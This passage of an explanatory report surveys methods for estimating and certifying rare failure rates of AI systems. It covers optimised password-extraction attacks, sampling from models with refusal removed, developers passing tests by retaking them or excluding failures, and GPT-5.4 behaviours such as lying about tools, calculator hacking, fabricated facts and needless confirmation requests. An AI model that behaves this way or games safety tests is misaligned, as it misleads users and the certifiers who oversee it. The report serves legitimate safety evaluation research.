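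In the first experiment, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, and about one in 300 was an attack optimised by computer search. Each forecast used 44 prompts to predict the worst of 891. Training reduced the typical forecast error on passwords not used in training from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. Simply training the model not to leak the password made it equally safe, but improved the forecasts less and changed the model's ordinary behaviour over 100 times as much. In three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4, partly because the forecasts were better to begin with.

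The second experiment used a program that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid without stepping on traps. About one layout in 650 was full of traps, and the others had none. The new training reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it 15-fold. After a further statistical correction, the reductions were 52-fold with the new training and 26-fold with ordinary training.

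In both experiments, the training pool already contained the rare kind of failure. The final test used new passwords but the same kinds of attack. Developers could use this method to make a known rare failure easier to forecast. There is no evidence yet that it would help with a failure they had not thought of, so the forecast for such a failure could be as wrong as before.

### Sampling from a less safe model

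Importance sampling makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw outputs from a second model, called the proposal, which fails more often than the real one. They weight each failure by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the proposal:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of outputs, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the real model and the proposal give output xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not.

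Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 outputs and the proposal once in ten, and every failure is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal. In 500 outputs, the proposal will fail about 50 times. Each failure counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the 50 add up to 0.05, and the estimated failure rate for the real model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 outputs from the real model, testers would have only a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

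In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built such proposals from five openly available language models by partly removing a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with refusing a request. On 313 harmful requests, their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 with only 500 outputs. The comparison is rough at that level, because the 10,000 direct samples used as a check would contain about one failure.

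Their direct samples also show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes get a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Wording mattered just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Only the second figure is high enough to check by direct sampling. Because the failure rate in use depends on how people phrase their requests, a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to it. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the probability for many queries and then extrapolating, much as Jones and colleagues do.

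In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extend importance sampling to rarer events. They adjust the model's weights step by step until the event becomes common, while keeping the adjusted model close enough to the original for the importance weighting to stay stable. They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, with training included. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, or a factor of about 16. That is impressive for 128 samples per estimate, but an error of that size could easily change a certification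 decision.

### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the real model can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the real model fails in two ways, each with probability one in 10,000, so its true failure rate is one in 5,000. The proposal fails in the first way once in ten outputs, but in the second way only once in ten million.

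A tester who draws 1,000 outputs from the proposal will see about 100 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimated failure rate will then be about one in 10,000, half the true rate. In one test out of 10,000, a failure of the second kind will appear, and its weight of 1,000 will push the estimate above 100%. The estimates average to the true rate only because these rare, impossibly high ones offset the thousands that are too low.

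The error here is only a factor of two. If the second way of failing were 100 times as common as the first in the real model, nearly every estimate would be about 100 times too low. The tester would have no warning, because the 100 observed failures would make the result look precise. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. A test set that misses a rare kind of query poses the same danger, but in this case the missing failures are in the model's outputs.

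One remedy is to sample only from the real model, without a separate proposal. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this and regularly shifts effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure. The method still needs a way to recognise those answers, and it could miss a failure that begins like an ordinary answer.

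Pernice and Aranguri combine a less safe model with extrapolation. They blend the word probabilities of the language model Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often, and extend the trend to the original model. This method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs and outperformed importance sampling. But the comparison measured how well each method separated requests that the model sometimes complies with from those it never complied with in 100,000 attempts, and a method that does this well could still get the rates wrong. The trend has also only been observed, not proven to hold, so extending it gives no upper bound on the true rate.

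### Proving part of the input space safe

For some programs, engineers can prove that no failure is possible on a large share of the inputs, and then test only the rest. Ray and Thakkar show how much testing this saves. If the unproved inputs make up a share w of those that arise in use, and the program fails on a share r of them, its overall failure rate is w × r. To show that the overall rate is below 10⁻⁹, testers only have to show that

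r ≤ 10⁻⁹ / w.

By the rule of three, that takes about 3w/10⁻⁹ trials without a failure, all with unproved inputs.

| Share of inputs left unproved (w) | Failure rate to rule out there | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | None | None |

In the last row, the program could fail on every unproved input and still meet the limit.

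Ray and Thakkar prove that the true rate lies within a calculated interval at the stated confidence, so the top of the interval is a valid upper bound. The interval's width depends on the sampling error, the share of inputs neither proved nor sampled, and any error in measuring the shares of inputs. If the proof is harder or the test is shorter, the interval is wider but still valid.

They illustrate the method with a small safety monitor that receives mostly low numbers. An automated solver proves that the monitor behaves correctly on every input below 50. Larger inputs make up about 0.57% of the total, so the failure rate can be no higher than that, even before any testing. The solver cannot determine what happens on these larger inputs, so the tool samples only from them. If it sampled from all inputs at random, only about one run in 175 would test a larger input. Even with this targeted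 sampling, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about 17 million trials without a failure, so the method greatly reduces testing only when the solver can prove correct behavior on almost all inputs.

The billion-to-one example is a calculation, whereas Ray and Thakkar's experiments had much looser targets and used small integer programs. They started with 601 programs from a public collection, of which 126 were suitable and ran to completion. Their tool found the exact failure rate for 59 of these. Plain sampling never found an exact rate, although its typical interval was narrower because many of the rates were close to zero. The combined method saved the most when failures were rare and confined to a part of the input space that the solver could isolate.

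The bound also depends on knowing the operational profile. Suppose engineers believe that one in a million operational inputs is unproved, and they run 3,000 trials on unproved inputs without a failure. If the true share is one in 1,000, the trials support a bound of only one in a million, 1,000 times weaker than the target. Ray and Thakkar assume the profile is known exactly and leave uncertainty about it to later work.

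When a neural network makes the decisions, the method is better suited to the simple monitor that checks the network than to the network itself. Engineers might prove that the monitor works for most of the commands it receives and test it on the rest, but they would have to measure w again whenever the network changed.

### Failures nobody has seen

If every sampled answer in a test is safe, every estimated elicitation probability is zero and testers have no line to extrapolate. Testers can avoid this if they can write down the harmful output in advance, because they can then calculate its probability from the model without sampling it. But the result covers only that wording, and most harmful answers can be worded in a great many ways. Extrapolation cannot estimate the risk of a kind of failure that nobody can describe.

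Importance sampling has a similar limit. If no input drawn from the proposal distribution causes a failure, the estimate is exactly zero, however high the real rate may be. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happens with the rarest events when testers search for inputs that trigger them.

If testers know that every harmful output is at least c times as likely under the proposal as under the real model, then n clean outputs from the proposal give an upper bound of 3/(cn) on the real model's rate of harmful outputs. With c at 1,000, 3,000 clean outputs would support a bound of one in a million. But testers probably cannot know c for a failure they have never seen. For example, removing a model's tendency to refuse should make it more willing to answer dangerous questions, but may not make it any more likely to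 sabotage a user's code.

Some methods need only a measure of how close the model is to failing, not an example of failure. Yang and colleagues use such a measure to guide their training. Parulekar and Liu divide the path to a failure into stages and multiply the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. Nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each would give a probability of one in a billion, without anyone having to wait for the failure to happen. Parulekar and Liu work with the model's internal activity instead of real inputs, and their estimate is only as accurate as their statistical description of that activity.

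ARC, the Alignment Research Center, has also tried estimating the chance of rare outputs by extrapolating from a model's internal activity. Its researchers give an example where this should work better than any search for inputs that cause the output. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a scrambled string, and finding an input that produces a chosen string is practically impossible, but you can estimate the chance of getting that string by treating the output as random. In ARC's tests on language models with one to four layers, however, extrapolation from internal activity was less accurate than importance sampling.

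Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice between such methods should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that tends to overestimate their probability, even if another is more accurate on average. But such a method doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because it can still underestimate the probability of the failure that matters.

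A proof can rule out failures that nobody has observed, but only if someone has defined them. Trials on the unproved inputs can also reveal unexpected failures, if the testers recognise them. The proof gives no protection against a harm outside the definition, so testers must still count clean trials over all the inputs to estimate how often that harm occurs.

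## Stopping rules and repeated attempts to pass

Classical confidence in a safety claim depends on how the tester decided when to stop, as well as on the number of trials and failures. Suppose two developers each report one failure in 4,740 trials, and the limit is one failure in 1,000. The first developer planned to run 4,740 trials and allow one failure. A system exactly at the limit would pass that test 5% of the time, so the record supports the claim that the failure rate is below the limit with 95% confidence.

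The second developer planned to claim a pass after 2,995 trials with no failures, but had one failure and carried on to 4,740 trials. A system with a failure rate at the limit could therefore pass with no failures in 2,995 trials or with one in 4,740, and its total chance of passing was 7.6%. If the developer was also prepared to go on to 6,290 trials with two failures and 7,750 with three, the chance rises to 10.8%. The data are the same as the first developer's, but the second procedure passes bad systems too often to give 95% confidence.

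Statisticians call this optional stopping. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that with no limit on extensions, someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every observation is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about optional stopping to the 1940s and research on extrasensory perception. Even so, in a survey they cite of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe the same practice with AI agents, in which a team watches a reliability dashboard and releases the system when the number looks good enough.

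### Retaking the test

Retaking a test does more damage than extending it. If a system at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, and the developer takes the test ten times independently and reports only a pass, the chance of a pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

A developer who starts again after every failure, until 2,995 clean trials in a row appear, will eventually pass any system that sometimes works. If the system's failure rate is at the limit of one in 1,000, this takes about 19,000 trials on average, including about 19 failures. It takes about 200,000 trials at twice that failure rate, 2.7 million at three times, and about 10¹⁵ at ten times, which is impractical. Automated tests of language models already run to hundreds of thousands of trials, so a patient developer could pass a system with twice the permitted failure rate.

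A certifier who knows about the retakes can correct for them, for example by dividing the 5% error rate between the attempts, with 2.5% for the first and half as much for each attempt after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. The first attempt then needs 3,687 clean trials instead of 2,995, and each later attempt needs 693 more than the one before.

### Betting against the claim

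An anytime-valid bound keeps its error guarantee however often the tester looks at the data and whenever collection stops. Ramdas and colleagues explain such bounds as a betting game. In a safety test, the developer bets against the claim that the system's failure rate is at least p₀. The developer starts with one unit of money and bets on each trial, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly p₀.

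If the developer stakes everything each time, a success multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p₀) and a failure loses it all. At a failure rate of p₀, the average result of a one-unit bet is

(1 − p₀) × 1/(1 − p₀) + p₀ × 0 = 1.

The developer's bets gain nothing on average if the true failure rate is p₀ and lose money if it is higher, so a large profit is evidence that the true rate is lower. For 95% confidence, the system is certified when the developer's money grows from 1 unit to 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If p₀ is one in 1,000, each success adds about 0.1% to the money, which reaches 20 units after 2,995 trials without a failure. The fixed test needs the same number of trials, because both methods require (1 − p₀)ⁿ to fall to 0.05.

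After one failure, the developer has no money left to bet, so no later run of successes can recover the loss. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) has a bound with the same weakness. The bound is on how often rewording a question leaves a language model's answer no worse, and a single counterexample sets it to zero.

The remedy is to hedge, by keeping some money back. Suppose the developer stakes 90% each time. A success then multiplies the money by

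0.1 + 0.9/0.999 = 1.0009,

and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. These two factors are also the ratios between the probabilities of each outcome at a failure rate of one in 10,000 and at one in 1,000. Ramdas and colleagues explain that a bet based on this ratio makes the money grow fastest if the lower rate is the true one, so this bet is aimed at a system ten times better than the limit.

Reaching 20 units with no failures now takes ln 20 / ln 1.0009, or about 3,330 trials. Each failure divides the total by ten, and recovering from it takes ln 10 / ln 1.0009, or about 2,560 more trials.

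| Failures | Trials if the tester chose this row in advance | Trials with the hedged bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | about 3,330 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 5,880 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 8,440 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | about 11,000 |

The hedged bet needs more trials in every row, but the developer doesn't have to choose a row beforehand. With this bet, a system whose true rate is a tenth of the limit is certain to pass eventually, after about 4,470 trials on average. The shortest fixed test would reject the same system 26% of the time.

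A system at half the limit does worse with this bet. It fails about once in 2,000 trials, but recovering from each failure takes 2,560 trials, so the developer loses money on average and has only about a 51% chance of ever reaching 20 units. A bet designed for that failure rate would eventually certify the system, after about 19,500 trials on average. The fixed test took about 31,400 trials and still rejected the system 5% of the time.

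A badly chosen bet wastes trials but doesn't make false certificates more likely. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, certification took 14.6 tasks on average with the best bet they tried and 403.9 with the worst, while the rate of false certificates stayed below 5% throughout. A developer who doesn't know what rate to aim for can divide the money between several bets and add up the results. Splitting the money equally between the two bets above would take at most 770 more trials than the first bet alone.

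### Why the developer may stop at any time

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. Applied to this game, it says that if the failure rate really is at least p₀, then

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α at 0.05, a developer who starts with one unit in a game that is fair or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the developer stops betting once they have 20 units, their average final amount can't exceed the one unit they started with. Reaching 20 units more than 5% of the time would make that average greater than one.

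The word "ever" means the 5% covers every moment at once, so the developer can check the results after each trial, stop when the budget runs out, or come back for more trials next month. But the developer must choose each bet before seeing its outcome. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies this rule to a test that also selects which prompts to check, so both the bets and the selection of prompts may depend only on earlier results. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality does not justify changing the later experiment. A developer who switches to easier prompts after a failure may still win the bet, but the winnings are weak evidence about the original mix of prompts.

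Clustered failures also remain a problem. The game tests the claim that the chance of failure is at least p₀ on every trial, whatever happened before, which is stronger than a claim about the average. Bhardwaj and colleagues show the difference with a system in which one coin toss decides whether every task succeeds or every task fails. Its average success rate is 50%, yet the rate would be certified as above 50% half the time.

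Bhardwaj and colleagues' software also never withdraws a certificate, which they tested by feeding it 340 failures in a row. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits how often a false certificate is ever issued. But it would be a poor rule for a certifier, because after 340 failures in a row, either the system has changed or the certificate was false when issued.

### Tests on agents and language models

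Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, found that certified early stopping saved nothing. The method asks a language model the same question up to 20 times and ranks the answers by how often they occur. Stopping once the most common answer is clear would save money, and Mouzouni derived an anytime-valid rule with at most a 5% chance of misidentifying that answer. But the rule needs at least 53 answers, even if they all agree, so it never took effect within the limit of 20. Another rule can stop after nine answers, but it isn't anytime-valid.

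The figure of 53 is specific to that rule, and a bet could reach a certificate with far fewer answers. Someone could take the model's first answer as the candidate and bet at even odds that each later answer will match it. If the candidate is not the most common answer, its probability is below one half, so the bet loses money on average. Each match doubles the money, so a stake of one unit grows to 32 after five matches, past the 20 needed for a certificate. Six identical answers would therefore be enough, well within the budget.

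The choice of method matters just as much in Mohandas (2026), *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*. The procedure samples up to 40 answers to a question and classifies the model's rate of invalid answers as within a limit, above it or undecided. With a limit of 40%, easy questions reportedly took 9.3 answers on average. That average can't have come from the published formula, which requires at least 17 answers to certify a question, even if every answer is valid. With an all-in bet, certification would take six valid answers.

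Mohandas's formula is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which also made the margin in Levy and Perl's certificate so wide. For a limit of one in 1,000, the formula would require about 3.4 million clean trials, compared with 3,330 for the hedged bet. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, found a similar but smaller gap when testing explanations of how neural networks work internally. Bounds based on betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than those based on Hoeffding's inequality.

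Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose what to test as well as when to stop. An auditor who suspects that a model is weak on some group of inputs can bet against the model on that group, look at the result and move on to another group. Winning the bet shows that the model falls below the required standard somewhere, and sometimes about 20 observations are enough. A second bet tests whether the auditor's search will ever find such a weakness. If the evidence indicates that it won't, the model passes the audit. Passing shows that the model meets the standard everywhere only if the auditor is good enough to find any weakness that exists.

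### What else to fix in advance

Anytime-valid bounds remove the need to plan when to stop, but they give no protection if the tester decides after seeing the results what counts as a failure or which trials to exclude. If a system fails once in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 630. If the tester then decides that the failed response was "malformed" and excludes it, the bound falls to about one in 1,000.

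In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 reasonable ways to test whether language models are prone to anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing among these tests.

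Vaccaro proposes that researchers register a plan by depositing a dated copy before they collect data. The plan gives the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the number of retries and the treatment of refused or malformed answers. If another model judges the results, the plan also gives that model's version and instructions. For a safety test, Kaur would add the harm categories, the harm rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the rule for the final decision. The judge determines which answers count as harmful, so a stricter judge gives a higher harm rate for the same answers.

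An organisation must also fix the acceptable failure rate before testing, but for a different reason. Changing it afterwards doesn't affect the bound, which stays at one in 630. But if the organisation sees this bound and then sets the limit at one in 500, no result could have changed its decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

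Keeping the version fixed is harder, because a developer whose system fails will want to repair it and try again. The repaired system is a new version, so its count of clean trials starts from zero. If the repairs achieve nothing, the ten versions amount to ten attempts by the same system, and a system whose failure rate is at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The developer also knows the old test questions by then and may have repaired the system only for those. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-generation system, handled this by limiting the number of changes, recording every failed attempt, and not reusing revealed test data as independent confirmation.

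Registration makes a failed prediction hard to hide. Bhardwaj and colleagues registered the prediction that two agents would fail together less often the less they had in common. Using a different model for the second agent reduced joint failures, but using one from a different company did not reduce them further. They reported that part of the prediction as a failure. Without a registered plan, they could have presented the successful comparison as the only one they had intended.

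Registration can't stop someone from trying many tests in private and then registering the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, though a dishonest researcher can lie about that. Registration also doesn't improve a poor plan, so a developer who registers an unrepresentative set of prompts and follows the plan exactly still learns little about failures in use.

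Vaccaro argues that registration still matters when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost makes it easy to search for a favourable result. Some economists consider registration pointless in that case because anyone can repeat the experiment. Vaccaro has the better argument, because an outsider who repeats the published test learns whether it gives the same result again, but not how many other tests the developer tried first.

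A developer can still plan for surprises by registering rules such as "if the pilot shows more than 90% accuracy, use the harder questions", and can depart from the plan openly if there is a good reason.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians reject the premise that the stopping plan matters. For both developers at the start of this section, the probability of the record at a given failure rate p is proportional to

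p(1 − p)⁴⁷³⁹.

Statisticians call this expression the likelihood, and the plan does not appear in it. Two assessors with the same prior must therefore reach the same conclusion about both systems. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) goes further and argues that hiding the stopping rule can't mislead readers who judge the result by its Bayes factor, a kind of likelihood ratio.

In the simplest case, this agrees with the betting approach, because the money in the hedged bet equals the Bayes factor for a failure rate of one in 10,000 against one in 1,000. When the money reaches 20 units, an assessor who initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the lower one a probability of 95%.

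The agreement can fail when the assessor has to spread a prior over many possible rates. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) discusses simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, in which each experiment stopped when the odds reached ten to one or after 25 observations. The odds stayed accurate, so hypotheses with odds of ten to one were right about ten times as often as they were wrong. But Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald show that the odds can be inaccurate when the prior is a convenient default and the true effect is a fixed value. They argue that only someone whose prior closely matches their real beliefs can ignore optional stopping altogether.

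*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes three things people mean when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. The first is that the result does not depend on the stopping rule, the second is that the final odds are accurate on average, and the third is that false positives stay rare in the classical sense. A certifier who has promised the public a limit on false certificates needs the third property, but the likelihood argument establishes only the first.

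Even a Bayesian with a perfect prior needs to see all the data. The developer who restarts after every failure can't mislead an assessor who sees the whole record, because 19 failures in 19,000 trials suggest a failure rate of about one in 1,000. But an assessor who sees only the last 2,995 clean trials doesn't know about any of those failures.

The likelihood then has to include the chance that the developer would report such a run. Suppose an assessor thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be at the limit or at a tenth of it. A single clean run of 2,995 trials has a probability of 5% in the first case and 74% in the second, so it raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 94%. If the developer made ten attempts and reported only a clean one, the chance of such a report is 40% in the first case and almost 100% in the second, so the probability of the lower rate rises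 to 71%. To know which figure applies, the assessor has to know how many attempts there were, which requires a complete log or a registered plan.

Bayesians also need to record their prior in advance. Under conservative Bayesian inference, 750 trials without a failure are enough to support a limit of one in 1,000 only if the assessor started out about 90% confident. An assessor who states the prior after seeing those trials has an incentive to report that much confidence.

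## Forecasts fixed before the outcomes are seen

A developer can also register a forecast of how often a system will fail, and check it once people are using the system. Such a forecast is outcome-blinded if its makers fixed it before they saw the outcomes, even if the outcomes were already in a log that nobody on the team had opened. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report forecasts of this kind that they made at OpenAI for a new ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4, and how those forecasts turned out.

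### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off just after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. The researchers added any important ones to their list and froze the graders, which are instructions that another model follows to decide whether a reply counts as each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast was the share of replies that the graders flagged. Once people were using GPT-5.4, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with it and compared the two rates.

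This method takes the test's operational profile from real use, so testers don't have to guess what users will ask. But the sample left out business customers, temporary chats, coding agents, conversations with attached files and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The method also simulates only one reply, so it can't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a long conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

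Using the same graders for the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader missed nine out of ten lies in both sets of replies, the forecast could match the outcome perfectly while both were ten times too low. A match therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't test the graders' accuracy, which needs separate checks. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated. Some of these graders infer the model's intent from its written reasoning, which may reveal intent less reliably in future models.

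The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine covered deception, such as lying about a tool's results. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for the earlier models when those outcomes were already available.

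### What the forecasts had to beat

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation forecasts rates better than assuming that each one will stay the same as for the previous model.
- It forecasts rates better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. This comparison covers nine categories of forbidden content.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies.

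To compare forecasts, they used a score that rewards a forecast for making the observed count likely. If the graders flag K of N replies, a forecast rate p scores

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. They averaged the difference in scores across categories and calculated how often chance alone would favour the simulation at least as strongly. For nine categories, this means reversing the sign of each difference in all 512 possible combinations and counting how many give an average at least as favourable as the real one.

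The table shows the resulting p-values at three stages. A value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Stage | Against "nothing changes" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, registered 6 March 2026 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, registered 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors found later | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. It had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The simulation did narrowly beat the challenging prompts. Of the 512 combinations, 24 were at least as favourable as the real result, which gives a p-value of about 0.047, and two more would have put it above 0.05.

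Both errors had made the simulation look better. One was a mistake in calculating the challenging-prompt forecasts. The other was a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, which the researchers had entered as 74 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. They found both errors after seeing the outcomes, and they say the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

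### Where the forecasts went wrong

The average hides large successes and failures. These are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
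| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 21 times too low. It implied that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common.

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. But the error on fabricated facts cancelled that advantage. The score gives the most weight to common behaviours, so the extremism forecast had little effect on the average even though it was 3.5 times too low. A certifier who cares most about rare and serious behaviours would need a different score.

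OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median error was also about a factor of 1.5, and repeating GPT-5.2's rates gave about the same median error. The largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about five for GPT-5.2's rates. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates over three releases, on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2's rates correlate with the actual rates about as well as the forecasts do, at roughly 0.87.

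Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, predicting the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in 8 of 11. That comparison favours the simulation, because the old rates are necessarily off by at least that factor in those categories. Nobody knows before release which categories will change this much.

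The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in forbidden content (92%), compared with seven for the challenging prompts. The Decoder listed the 92% among its key points. The researchers' forum post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the figure to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, and the rest were retrospective. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show a change. When small changes are included, each method correctly predicted seven of GPT-5.4's nine directions.

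To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that users had already had with it. Because these conversations came from the model's real use, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed it. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the errors, so the next blinded forecast will be the first to test it.

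Realistic tests are harder to build when the model uses tools, because a coding agent may depend on hundreds of files and network responses that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network access. They then used a third model to distinguish real work from simulated work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where guessing would give 50%.

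### What the researchers knew, and when

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (Nolan, 2026). Williams and colleagues date their first registration to 6 March but describe it as before the release. The one-day discrepancy hardly matters, because the conversations they used to check the forecasts took place from 12 to 26 March.

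On 20 April the researchers registered new forecasts, after making the simulation more realistic but keeping the same categories, dates, hypotheses and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they made the main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, though more than six weeks after the release. OpenAI called these forecasts "pre-registered" in its announcement and did not mention the revision.

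These forecasts are still much better evidence than a retrospective fit. The researchers had not seen the outcomes, so they could not try ten versions of the simulation and keep the one that matched. In the retrospective studies of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they could have done this without meaning to.

The revised forecasts are weaker evidence than forecasts published before release. The outcomes were already in OpenAI's logs, and outsiders have to trust that nobody on the team had looked. By 20 April, users and OpenAI staff had also seen millions of replies and could have noticed the model's habits. Someone who had heard that GPT-5.4 often lied about its tools, for example, might have worked harder on making the simulated tools realistic. There is no sign that this happened, but a registration date can't rule it out. The revised forecasts also came too late to affect the decision to release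 the model.

OpenAI published some forecasts on release day in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which gives rates for eleven categories of forbidden content. The card estimates that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, so about 47 per 100,000 would break it. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000. Across all eleven categories, the median error was a factor of about 1.9, compared with about 1.6 for the revised forecasts. Ten of the eleven published forecasts were too low, although OpenAI had expected its other safeguards to make the real rates even lower than forecast. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed its graders between the forecasts and the measurements.

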